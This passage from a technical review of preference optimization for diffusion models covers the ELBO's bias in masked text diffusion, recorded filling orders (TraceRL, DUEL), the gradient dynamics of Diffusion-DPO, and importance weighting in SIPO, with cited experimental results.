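There are 24 orders, but suppose that only these two were possible and that they were equally likely. Their log-probabilities are −6.91 and −5.52, so the ELBO is their average, −6.21. The text's actual probability is the average of the two probabilities, 0.0025, whose logarithm is −5.99. The ELBO is 0.22 too low because it averages the logarithms rather than the probabilities.

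If the model always started with "violin", the text's log-probability would be −5.52, and the ELBO would be 0.69 too low. If the model always wrote from left to right, the ELBO would be 0.69 too high. So the ELBO is a lower bound only for a sampler that fills blanks in random order.

The two products differ because the network's predictions are inconsistent with each other. If they all came from one joint distribution, the chain rule would give the same product for every order, and with one token per step the ELBO would be exact.

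A single mask also gives a very rough estimate. If t = 0.5 and the mask hides "plays" and "violin", to which the network gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the estimate is −9.2. If t = 0.25 and the mask hides only "the", with a probability of 0.9, the estimate is −0.4. The first mask leaves "She" and "the" visible, which happens in neither order. Like fresh noise in an image model, this mask trains the network on a state that the sampler would not have reached.

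For losers, the ELBO has the same loophole as in image models. Training could reduce the left-to-right product from 0.001 to 0.0001, which would lower the ELBO by 1.15, but a model that always starts with "violin" would produce the text just as often as before. *SPG* (2025) uses another two-probability example to argue for using a lower bound to raise a likelihood and an upper bound to lower one. The lower bound responds most to the smaller probability, which may contribute little to the total.

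### Replaying the filling order

If a deterministic rule chooses which blanks to fill at each step, only one filling order can produce a given text. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) recovers that order by replaying generation. At each step, the network predicts tokens, the rule selects the next blanks, and the text's own tokens fill them. Summing the log-probabilities of those tokens gives the text's exact log-likelihood, even if the model did not generate the text.

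Unlike inverting an image sampler, replay runs forwards and doesn't require guessing any states, because the stored text supplies every token it needs.

Turok and colleagues tested LLaDA on six multiple-choice tasks by selecting the answer with the highest likelihood. Average accuracy was 54.3% when they estimated the ELBO from 128 random samples. With the same weights, exact likelihoods raised accuracy to 56.8% when the blanks were filled in order of the model's confidence, highest first, and to 58.5% when they were filled from left to right. The errors in the ELBO evidently do not always cancel between competing answers, though a DPO margin also subtracts the reference model's scores, which may cancel more of the error. Part of the improvement may come from a better order, since left to right did best even though LLaDA usually fills blanks in order of confidence.

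Replay needs one network run per step, so it takes a lot of compute for long answers. It does not cover samplers that choose blanks at random or erase tokens they have already filled. In preference training, the current and reference models might also fill the same text in different orders, so each would need its own replay. Turok and colleagues trained no models, so they did not test the effect on DPO.

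### What LLaDA 1.5 proves and gains

In LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues keep the ELBO and reduce the variance of its estimate, a method they call variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). Let ŝ be the estimated margin multiplied by β. They prove that the bias in the average loss is at most the average standard deviation of ŝ. The variance that the random masks add to a single pair's loss is at most four times the average variance of ŝ.

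Both results measure error relative to a loss with exactly computed ELBOs, so neither covers path error.

For each answer, VRPO draws eight masking rates and one mask at each rate, then runs the current and reference models on the same masked text. Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of an ELBO estimate is inversely proportional to the number of masks and that, for a fixed number of masks, the variance is lowest when each mask has its own rate. They test these choices separately on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult open-ended requests.

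| Masks per answer | Masking rates | Same masks for both models | Variance of ŝ | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 8 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

Lower variance mostly goes with better scores, but the last row is an exception. Using separate masks for the two models raises the variance about a thousandfold, yet GSM8K falls by only 0.8 points and Arena-Hard improves. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. Extra masks may also help partly by giving the model more training per answer, since eight masks take about eight times the computation of one.

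Training LLaDA with the full method on 350,000 preference pairs raised its GSM8K score from 78.6 to 83.3 and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 62.2 to 66.2. Its score on a harder mathematics test rose only from 42.2 to 42.6. Some of the training answers came from stronger language models, so the data had source mismatch too. Without a comparison run that used exact likelihoods or recorded orders, these results don't show how much the ELBO's remaining error lowers the scores.

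Later large models still use the ELBO. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes DPO on 1.5 million pairs for a model family of up to 100 billion parameters. Each ELBO estimate uses only one random sample. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) computes the bound block by block for reinforcement learning. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists SDPO, which splits the preference objective into separate steps and matches a posterior at each one.

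### Training on the recorded order

A developer who generates new answers can record the order in which the model fills the blanks. TraceRL, from *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does this. For each step, the training loss scores the newly filled tokens given only the tokens visible at that point. TraceRL uses rewards instead of preference pairs, but it involves the same choice between recorded and random states.

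The clearest comparison from Wang and colleagues uses ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's answers to 2,000 mathematics problems. The answers had no filling order for Dream, so the researchers rebuilt one by having Dream repeatedly select the two blanks where its confidence was highest, then grouped neighbouring selections into steps of 16 tokens. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

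| How training hides tokens | Tokens processed (millions) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, one mask per answer | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| At random, 35 masks per answer | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| In left-to-right blocks, at random within each block | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| In left-to-right blocks, with twice as many masks | 78.4 | 53.4 |
| In Dream's preferred order | 39.2 | 54.4 |

For the same amount of processing, the preferred order scores 9.3 points higher than fully random masks. Going through the text in blocks of 16 tokens accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the finer order accounts for the other 1.8. With SDAR-4B, a model that writes in blocks of four, the preferred order scored 71.3 and random masks within each block scored 70.4. Most of the harm from random masking in this test therefore seems to come from hiding early text while showing later text.

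#### Which tokens stay hidden

*CT-OPD* (2026), which concerns the training of diffusion vision-language models on a teacher's predictions, gives an exact formula for the difference between recorded and random masks. Suppose that n of an answer's L tokens are hidden. Let π_i be the probability that the recorded order leaves token i hidden, and let d_i be the average loss on that token when it is hidden. Then

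recorded loss − random loss = (L/n) Cov(π_i, d_i^random) + (1/n) Σ π_i (d_i^recorded − d_i^random)

The covariance reflects which tokens are hidden. A rule that fills high-confidence blanks first leaves difficult tokens until late, so they appear as blanks in more training states. The sum reflects the visible text around the hidden tokens, which can make the same token easier or harder to predict. When every token is hidden, both terms are zero.

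#### Random masks with less variance

Wang and colleagues found that TraceRL learned faster than random masking in reinforcement learning. Random masking could have been slower because its estimates were noisy or because it trained on the wrong states. *SLIM-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether random masking could catch up if it were less noisy. It replaced the random masking rates with three fixed rates, chosen by a standard method of numerical integration, and computed one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) supports using a single ratio, because the ELBO bounds the log-probability of an entire answer but its individual terms do not approximate the probabilities of individual tokens.

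SLIM-RL also uses a more cautious decoder to generate its training answers. The table gives MATH500 scores for SDAR-4B without that change, so all the trained models learned from answers made with the same kind of decoder.

| Training | Blocks of 16 | Blocks of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.18 | 10.73 |
| Plain random masks | 12.82 | 15.36 |
| TraceRL | 25.04 | 46.76 |
| SLIM-RL's random masks | 26.29 | 47.22 |

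Plain random masking barely works with blocks of 16, but the improved version slightly beats TraceRL. The recorded order was only approximate in that test, because TraceRL merged every four steps to save computation. With blocks of four, TraceRL kept every step, and the two methods performed almost equally. They tied at 88.07 on GSM8K.

This is good evidence that random masking can work without a recorded order, but the choice of states can still matter. SLIM-RL masks more of the early blocks than of the later ones. With the cautious decoder, replacing that schedule with uniform masking reduced the full method's score from 32.91 to 27.00.

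Zhao and colleagues also set an unusually short limit of 256 tokens per answer. Wang and colleagues allowed 2,000 and measured 67.4 for the same untrained model with blocks of four. Its answers averaged 548 tokens, so the shorter limit must have cut off many of them, and part of the improvement in the table probably comes from learning to answer briefly.

*GDSD* removes the likelihood ratio, and with it the ratio's error. It trains the current model on randomly masked text to match a mixture of earlier and reference predictions, shifted according to each answer's reward. This raised accuracy over earlier ELBO-based methods by up to 19.6% on planning tasks with Dream-7B, but by at most 5% with LLaDA-8B. Because the masks are still random, the training states still differ from the states the decoder visits.

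#### The cost of exact orders

Scoring a recorded order exactly normally takes one network run per step. In *d2*, Wang, Turok and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by dividing the order into segments and using one run for each. They report better results on LLaDA than earlier reinforcement learning methods with the same computation. They also devised a way to score the whole order in one run, but it requires a model whose blanks do not influence one another. LLaDA does not meet that condition, and the shortcut gave an average log-probability of −3.05 per token instead of the correct −0.13.

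Recording the order also does not settle whether training should change it. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of which blank to fill next as another decision to reward, and scores the positions with the model's own token probabilities. An earlier method, DCoLT, learns the order with a separate component. When trained on every recorded step, DCoLT reached similar accuracy on GSM8K but trained at about a sixth of the speed.

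## What the training ends up reinforcing

Diffusion-DPO trains on states built from fresh noise, which the sampler may never reach. Its loss depends only on the difference between the winner's and the loser's denoising errors, so it can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images. Several experiments show this happening. Path error could cause this, but so could source mismatch, unreliable labels or over-optimization (improving the training objective past the point where the images improve).

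### The gradient of one pair

Write e^w and e^l for the current model's squared errors on the noised winner and loser, and B for βTw_t. Let Δ be the term in square brackets in the Diffusion-DPO loss, (e^w − e^w_ref) − (e^l − e^l_ref). The gradient of the loss is then

B sigmoid(BΔ) (∇e^w − ∇e^l)

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Linear-DPO* and interpret it as ordinary fine-tuning on the winner combined with reversed fine-tuning on the loser. They obtain the same result for rectified flow by assuming a sampler that adds noise. The reference model's errors do not depend on θ, so they affect the size of the step but not its direction.

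The loss contains only separate noised copies of two finished images, not denoising trajectories, although Lai and colleagues describe its effect as a nudge towards winner-like trajectories and away from loser-like ones. The difference matters less at high noise levels, where noised winners, noised losers and the sampler's own states all overlap. Near the clean end, x_t is almost identical to the stored image. If another model made that image, the sampler may never reach a state close to it, and the update then affects real outputs only because the network uses the same weights for every input.

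The update also has no natural stopping point. Take a noisy state that noised winners and noised losers reach equally often, and suppose that the average noise behind it is 0.4 for the winners and 0.6 for the losers. Fine-tuning on winners alone moves the network's prediction to 0.4 and stops there. The DPO gradient is proportional to

(prediction − 0.4) − (prediction − 0.6) = 0.2

The prediction cancels out, so the push is equally strong whatever the prediction's current value. Training therefore pushes the prediction past 0.4 and continues until the sigmoid weight shrinks.

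That weight behaves almost like a switch. Li and colleagues give 2,500 as a typical value of B. With Δ = 0 the sigmoid is 0.5, but it drops to 0.08 once the current model has improved the difference in errors by 0.001. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly contribute little, while pairs it ranks incorrectly get nearly full weight.

Li and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line that never falls below a small positive value, and slowly update the reference model toward the current one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised PickScore (multiplied by 100, as in the rest of this section) to 21.77, compared with 21.19 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.37 for fine-tuning on winners. All three methods add fresh noise to the same images, so this sizeable gain did not require changing how the path is constructed.

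### How the margin grows while both rewards fall

In DPO, an image's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio. At a rebuilt state, this reward is proportional to the reference model's error minus the current model's. Suppose training raises the winner's error from 1.00 to 1.04 and the loser's from 1.05 to 1.25. The winner's reward falls by 0.04 and the loser's by 0.20, in units of squared error. The margin between them grows by 0.16, so the loss decreases.

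Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, work out when this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights. Leaving out the common factor in front, a small step of size η changes the errors by

winner: −η (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

loser: +η (‖g_l‖² − g_w·g_l)

The margin therefore grows by η‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the winner's error rises whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². For example, if the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, then g_w·g_l is 1.5. The winner's error rises by 0.5η and the loser's by 7.5η, so the margin grows by 7η.

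Two images made for the same prompt often have similar gradients, which makes this more likely. The process can also reinforce itself, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. As the model gets worse at denoising the loser, the loser's gradient grows, at least until the sigmoid weight brings the pair's contribution close to zero.

Fu and colleagues observed both errors rising during 2,000 updates of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, while the margin moved in the intended direction. Their remedy multiplies the loser's gradient by

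(1 − μ) ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l)

whenever the two gradients point in similar directions, with the result limited to at most 1. To save computation, they use gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its weights, and the constant μ leaves room for the inaccuracy. The table shows scores on the HPS test prompts, multiplied by 100.

| Training | PickScore, SD 1.5 | HPS, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | HPS, SDXL |
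|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | 26.97 | 22.90 | 29.00 |
| Winners only | 21.68 | 28.38 | 22.28 | 28.83 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 22.88 | 29.27 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 21.74 | 28.27 | 23.08 | 29.38 |

The safeguard changes neither the images nor the way training rebuilds their paths, so the gain must come from restraining the loser's term. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9, which leaves the loser's gradient at a tenth of the strength the bound allows. Training is then close to fine-tuning on the winners, and the two methods get similar scores.

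Over-optimization is the simplest explanation for the rising errors. In a longer run without the safeguard, PickScore and HPS rose at first, then levelled off or declined. The effect can also occur without path error. *Unintentional Unalignment* documents that language models trained with DPO can lose probability on both the preferred and the rejected answer, even though their likelihoods are exact.

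Path error makes the curves harder to interpret. With fresh noise, the implicit reward can fall either because the image has become less likely or because the model now reaches the same image by paths that look less like noised copies. A plot of denoising errors cannot distinguish the two. Measuring the actual probability of a few stored images before and after training would help, though it might take a lot of computation.

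### The nearly clean steps

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, looked for the noise levels that cause the trouble. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO and plotted the implicit rewards of winners and losers under three settings:

- With t drawn at random from 0 to 1000, both rewards fluctuated and fell, and the gap between them stayed small.
- With t restricted to 60 to 1000, the gap widened, but both rewards still fell.
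- When training used importance weights and skipped steps whose weight was below 0.9, the winners' reward rose and the losers' fell.

The weight compares the next state's probability under the model with its probability under the noising process. Weights below 0.9 occurred at t from 0 to 63. These are the nearly clean steps, which the sampler reaches last, although Yang and colleagues call them early. At t = 63, the usual Stable Diffusion schedule still keeps about 97% of the image's signal.

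A low weight can reflect more than path error, because the noising process has an advantage in this comparison. Its next-state distribution depends on the finished image, which the network has to guess. Averaged over that distribution, the logarithm of the weight is −w_t‖ε − ε_θ‖², so it is negative even for a perfectly trained network. The factor w_t also grows steeply near the clean end, where each sampler step has very little spread and faint noise is hard to tell from fine detail. Low weights would therefore appear at these steps even if the rebuilt paths followed the path posterior exactly.

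Measured by distance, path error should be smallest when t is near 0. Every path to an image ends at that image, so any reconstruction puts x_t close to the right place there. For an image the model made itself, these would be the most accurately reconstructed states in the path.

Source mismatch is a more plausible explanation. Most Pick-a-Pic images come from other models, and little noise remains at these steps to hide the difference. Gradient variance could also be responsible, since the network has to predict noise that is barely present in its input. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because removing the steps removes both the unfamiliar states and the noisy gradients.

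The labels must contain a usable signal, because restricting t widened the gap between winners and losers with the same labels. The curve for random t doesn't show this on its own, since label noise would produce a similar one. If the labels were pure chance, winners and losers would have the same reward on average, and any general damage to the network would lower both. The signal is probably uneven across pairs. In an experiment in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO learned fastest and finished best on the pairs with the largest difference in reward, and improved the model only slowly on the pairs with the smallest.

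Both rewards kept falling even without the cleanest steps, so those steps cannot be the only cause. Over-optimization may account for much of the rest. Yang and colleagues list a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the rate Fu and colleagues used for the same model. If the diagnostic runs also used that rate, large parameter updates may have made the instability worse, though Fu and colleagues saw both errors rise even at the lower rate.

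The third setting looks best, but its results may overstate how well the method works. It skips low-weight steps, which are states where the current model has become bad at denoising. If the plotted rewards cover only the remaining steps, some of the winners' apparent improvement could come from dropping the worst cases. Plotting the rewards of all three runs over the same fixed set of noised images would settle this.

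### Training on images from stronger models

Yang and colleagues also tested a much larger mismatch by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a Rapidata dataset of 700,000 preference-labelled images from stronger models such as FLUX and DALL-E 3. They call the dataset "unlike" because Stable Diffusion 1.5 can hardly produce such images.

With plain Diffusion-DPO, accuracy on the HPS v2 benchmark dropped below that of the original model. The rewards oscillated, and the gap between winners and losers stayed small and unstable. Adding importance weights prevented the drop but brought no clear improvement over the original model.

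This experiment changes the source and the path together. The images come from outside Stable Diffusion 1.5, and their noised copies are also further from any states its sampler reaches. Source mismatch is the more natural explanation, because even perfectly rebuilt paths would run through states that the model almost never reaches. Path error could add to the damage, since the model has been trained less on denoising such images and its own paths to them may differ more from the noised copies.

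The new dataset also has its own annotators and prompts, so differences in labelling may matter. Over-optimization is another possibility, and Yang and colleagues report late declines on data closer to the model. Fine-tuning on the winners alone would have been a useful comparison, because an improvement would have meant that the images were usable and the preference loss was the problem. It is unclear whether the importance weights corrected the training or only reduced how much the model learned from images it could not use.

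### When the losing image becomes more likely

*Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, ICCV 2025), which introduces Revised Direct Preference Optimization (RDPO), reports movement in the opposite direction. Most of its evidence concerns D3PO, which trains on paths that the model sampled itself, so reconstruction cannot explain the problems the paper describes.

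#### Which step deserves the credit

D3PO assumes that if one finished image beats another, every step on its path was also better. Diffusion-DPO makes the same assumption about noised states. Suppose that at some step the winner's expected final reward falls from 6.0 to 5.8, while the loser's rises from 4.0 to 4.5. D3PO reinforces the winner's step and discourages the loser's, although the loser's step was better. This mislabeling can happen even when the images are ranked correctly and the path is exact.

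Some later methods score each noisy state by applying a reward model to the clean image that the network predicts from it. Wu and colleagues argue that these estimates are biased because each score reflects everything since the start of generation, and that a step's own reward should be the change in the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, crediting every step with the final result gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average, so "biased" may be too strong for the general case. That guarantee does not hold for DPO, which passes the comparison through a sigmoid.

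The correction also cannot change how the two candidates for x_{t−1} rank. RDPO draws both from the same x_t, so subtracting the earlier score takes the same amount from each. As printed, however, the formula subtracts the later score from the earlier one, which would favour the worse candidate.

Yet Wu and colleagues report a difference in practice. When they generated eight candidates at every step and kept the best, the final aesthetic score was 6.24 if they ranked candidates by the change in score and 6.02 if they ranked them by the score itself. Their code may do something that the formula does not describe, or the difference may be due to chance.

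#### Rising probability and the penalty

Wu and colleagues also tracked the log-ratio of the losing samples during D3PO training. It kept rising with all three rewards they tried (aesthetic score, ImageReward and image compressibility). They conclude that DPO can make undesirable images more likely, because the loss only requires the winners' probability to rise faster than the losers'.

The loss does permit this, but the curve may have a more ordinary explanation. The average log-ratio depends on which model made the images:

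images from the reference model: average of log p_θ/p_ref = −KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), which is never positive

images from the current model: average of log p_θ/p_ref = KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref), which is never negative

The same holds for whole sampled paths. As Wu and colleagues describe it, D3PO samples its pairs from the model being trained. If the plotted losers are new samples, their log-ratio can rise just because the model has moved away from the reference. Suppose training on an aesthetic reward has led the model to produce mostly close-up portraits. Both images in a new pair are then likely to be close-ups, so even the loser is more probable than under the reference model. Meanwhile, the images that lost at the start of training may have become less probable. Tracking a fixed set of them would show whether they had.

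This also helps explain why rewards fall in one experiment and rise in another. If the reference model generated a fixed dataset, the average true log-ratio on that dataset must fall as the trained model changes. Pick-a-Pic comes from several other models, so its average can rise or fall.

The penalty in RDPO is meant to reduce the preference margin by λ times any increase in the loser's log-probability over the reference model. It has no effect on losers that have become less likely. The printed loss has the opposite sign and would reward the increase, but the code presumably used the intended sign, since the reported curves show the penalty keeping the losers' log-ratio down.

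Adding the penalty to D3PO raised the aesthetic score on animal prompts from 6.46 to 7.33, compared with 5.79 for the untrained model. It also improved SPO by 0.65 and TailorPO by 0.85. A very large λ of 10,000 made training collapse.

The aesthetic scorer chose the winners in these runs, so a higher score from it is weak evidence of better images. A test on unfamiliar prompts is somewhat more informative. After training on animals, D3PO scored 5.20 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, slightly below the untrained model's 5.28, while RDPO scored 5.77. When Wu and colleagues tripled the amount of training, D3PO and SPO collapsed but RDPO kept improving.

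Over-optimization fits these results best. The paths were real, the images came from the model in training, and an automatic scorer applied the same standard to every pair. Wrong credit for individual steps may have contributed, but the penalty produced large gains without correcting it.

### Images worse than the model's own

The quality of the stored images matters as well as their source. In the InPO experiments, fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic's winners improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made Stable Diffusion XL worse, and Lu and colleagues saw this decline with any amount of fine-tuning. They cite an observation from the Diffusion-DPO paper that the dataset's quality lies between that of the two models. Fu and colleagues found the same reversal, as did Li and colleagues, who measured a drop in PickScore on Stable Diffusion XL from 22.29 to 21.71.

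Path error cannot explain this, because fine-tuning on finished images is ordinary denoising training, for which fresh noise is the correct choice. Label noise is also a poor explanation, because even a wrongly chosen winner is still a Pick-a-Pic image of roughly the same quality. Over-optimization would normally allow some improvement before the decline, but Lu and colleagues saw none. The remaining explanation is the source of the images. Neither model generated them, and they are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own output but worse than Stable Diffusion XL's.

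Preference training on the same data can still improve Stable Diffusion XL, as InPO did. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO raised the model's PickScore to 22.71.

The gradient may explain this. In the earlier example, the winners' average noise was 0.4 and the losers' was 0.6. If a strong model already predicts 0.3, fine-tuning on the winners pulls its prediction back to 0.4, while DPO pushes it further below 0.3. A comparison between two mediocre images can therefore improve a better model, but only if moving from loser to winner is still an improvement at that model's level, which the loss does not check.

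The loser's term therefore limited improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it is necessary on Stable Diffusion XL, where any improvement has to come from the contrast between the winner and the loser.

### Real photographs as winners

If the stored images are not good enough, developers could use photographs instead. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 512 pairs without asking anyone to compare images. The winner in each pair is a professional photograph. To make the loser, they used software to find the photograph's most eye-catching region and an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to repaint it, which usually made it worse. They discarded pairs where the damage was hard to see.

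Training has two stages. The first is a warm-up that teaches the model to denoise the photographs better than it denoises its own current samples, with both measured against the reference model. The second is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. HPSv3 is a newer preference score, and DeQA rates technical image quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
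|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Photographs, pairs only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Photographs, warm-up only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Photographs, both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pick-a-Pic images, both stages | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Popular Civitai images, both stages | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

Training with both stages on 512 pairs matches or beats Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same method reached a PickScore of 22.80, compared with 22.70 for Diffusion-DPO and 22.42 before training. Diffusion-DPO lowered that model's DeQA score from 4.09 to 3.96, while training on photographs raised it to 4.26. Eighteen participants in a user study also preferred the model trained on photographs.

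The pairs in this experiment have unusually clean labels, since the loser is a damaged copy of the winner. Yet the pairs alone added only 0.09 to PickScore, which suggests that label noise is not the main obstacle in Pick-a-Pic. They did produce most of the gain in DeQA, which is plausible for pairs that differ mainly in visible damage.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the distance between photographs and the model's own output. The warm-up reduces this distance, and the better results after it support this source-mismatch explanation. But the warm-up also improves the model directly, and it raised PickScore and HPSv3 more than the pairs did.

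The warm-up changes the noisy states as well as the images. Its positive examples are photographs with fresh noise added, while its negative examples are noisy states from the current model, with that model's own noise prediction as the target. Some of the benefit could therefore come from training on states closer to those the sampler visits. Running the warm-up with fresh noise added to the model's finished images would separate this effect from the benefit of moving towards the photographs.

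When Chen and colleagues applied the same two stages to popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website where users share models and pictures, they got higher scores on all three measures than with photographs. Even Pick-a-Pic images did better than photographs on PickScore and HPSv3, though not on DeQA. PickScore is not a neutral measure here, because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic and Chen and colleagues also used it to select the 512 photographs. The results suggest that the choice of images and the preparation of the model can matter more than the number of labelled pairs, even when every image goes through the same fresh-noise reconstruction during preference training.

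## Correcting for off-policy data with importance weights

Importance weighting is the standard statistical remedy for data from the wrong distribution. It counts some examples more heavily than others so that the whole set represents the intended distribution. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied it to preference training of diffusion models in *SDPO*, and renamed the method SIPO in 2026. SIPO and a simpler version, DPO-C&M, make training much more stable. However, much of the improvement seems to come from skipping certain steps, and the weights do not correct for where the images came from.

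### Making one dataset stand in for another

Suppose 80% of the images in a dataset are portraits and 20% are landscapes, while the current model generates 30% portraits and 70% landscapes. If each portrait has a value of 1 and each landscape has a value of 5, the average value of the model's images is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, but the average over the dataset is 1.8.

Multiplying and dividing by the data distribution q gives the model's average from the stored images:

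average of f under p = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] f(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. Portraits get 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and landscapes get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 5 = 3.8, which equals the average under p.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. Among 100 stored images, the 20 landscapes carry 70% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 39. The 100 weighted images give an estimate about as precise as 39 fresh images from the model would.

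Developers often clip the weights to reduce this noise. With 100 images, limiting the weights to between 0.9 and 1.1 cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.68 to 0.18. But the estimate then averages 1.82, which is hardly better than with no weights. In this example, clipping reduces the total error only for datasets of 11 images or fewer.

Weighting also fails if the dataset has no landscapes. The portraits then get a weight of 0.3, and the weighted average is 0.3. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 1. Neither result reflects that landscapes are worth 5, because reweighting portraits adds no information about landscapes. It is harmless for the dataset to include images that the model never makes, because they get a weight of zero. If a developer trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 on Pick-a-Pic, correct weights would be close to zero for most of the dataset, and the dataset would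 still lack the images that the model does make.

### Why weights over whole paths explode

The weight of a path is the product of the probability ratios of its steps. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, give the exact distribution of one such ratio when the old and new models add the same amount of Gaussian noise. Let λ be the squared distance between the two predicted means, measured in standard deviations of the step. Over steps sampled from the old model,

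log ratio ~ N(−λ/2, λ)

The ratio itself has a mean of 1, a median of e^(−λ/2) and a variance of e^λ − 1.

The log-ratios of the individual steps add along the path, and so do the λs if they do not depend on the state. Suppose λ is 0.1 at each of 50 steps. The ratio for a single step then has a median of 0.95 and a variance of only 0.11. For the whole path, λ is 5, and the ratio has a median of 0.08 and a variance of 147. This reduces the effective sample size by a factor of e^5, from 1,000 paths to about seven.

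λ reaches 0.1 after very little training. A state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 values, and shifting the prediction for each by 0.0025 standard deviations is enough.

Flow-GRPO code usually avoids the explosion by averaging the log-probability over the values in a state instead of summing it. For a state with 16,384 values, this is the same as taking the 16,384th root of the ratio, so the result is no longer an importance weight. In a small test model, Wang, Priye and colleagues measured an averaged λ of 0.0054 at the last step, and the weights looked almost perfectly uniform. Their mean and variance figures imply about 16,400 values per state, so the full λ was about 89 and the true ratio would have had a median of about e^−44.

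Averaging also explains why the ratios in Flow-GRPO have a mean below 1, as *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) observes. A true probability ratio has a mean of 1 over samples from the old model, but averaging the log-probabilities reduces the random spread of the log-ratio far more than its downward shift. Good samples then rarely reach the upper clipping limit, so clipping restrains bad samples more than good ones. *GRPO-Guard* removes the shift and makes the spread more even across steps, which makes clipping work better but does not turn the ratio back into an importance weight.

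Text models face the same choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that the raw product of hundreds of token ratios nearly always falls outside the usual clipping range, so the gradient vanishes. GSPO, a reinforcement learning method for text, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead. That mean stays so close to 1 that the clipping range is only about 0.0001 wide.

### DPO-C&M weights one step at a time

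DPO-C&M, short for clipping and masking, avoids long products by using the ratio for a single step:

u_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0)

The denominator is the noising posterior, the distribution of the next state when both the noisy state and the finished image are known. Yang and colleagues also allow an earlier version of the model in the denominator. One training step then works as follows:

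1. Add fresh noise to the winner and loser, as in Diffusion-DPO.
2. Compute the ratio u_t and skip the step if it is below 0.9.
3. Otherwise, clip the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
4. Multiply the Diffusion-DPO loss by the clipped ratio.

The printed loss includes the clipping but omits the rule for skipping steps. The omission matters because clipping alone cannot remove a step from the loss. With ε = 0.1, clipping raises a ratio of 0.001 to 0.9, so the step keeps 90% of its influence. The skipping threshold removes only about the 60 least noisy of the 1,000 noise levels (see the previous section). On the remaining steps, the largest possible weight is 22% above the smallest. DPO-C&M is therefore close to ordinary Diffusion-DPO with about 6% of the noise levels removed.

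The mask can also change during training. As the model gets worse at denoising an image, u_t typically falls, and once it drops below the threshold, the pair stops contributing at that step. This limits how much training can gain by making the model worse at denoising the losing image, much like the cap on the loser's error in *PrefPI*. That limit could explain much of the improved stability, even without any correction of the data distribution.

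*Flow-DPPO* (2026) points out that in Flow-GRPO, two paths from identical models can receive different clipping decisions because their random noise differs. A mask based on one noisy draw can also vary by chance.

### What the weight corrects

Source mismatch motivates SIPO. Yang and colleagues begin with the weight p_θ(x_0)/q(x_0), where q is the distribution of the stored images, as in the example with portraits and landscapes. But they compute a largely unrelated ratio, u_t, in which q is the noising posterior.

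Computing the first weight would require the probability that the generators behind Pick-a-Pic, at their various guidance scales, would produce each stored image. It would also require p_θ(x_0), which path-based training was designed to avoid computing.

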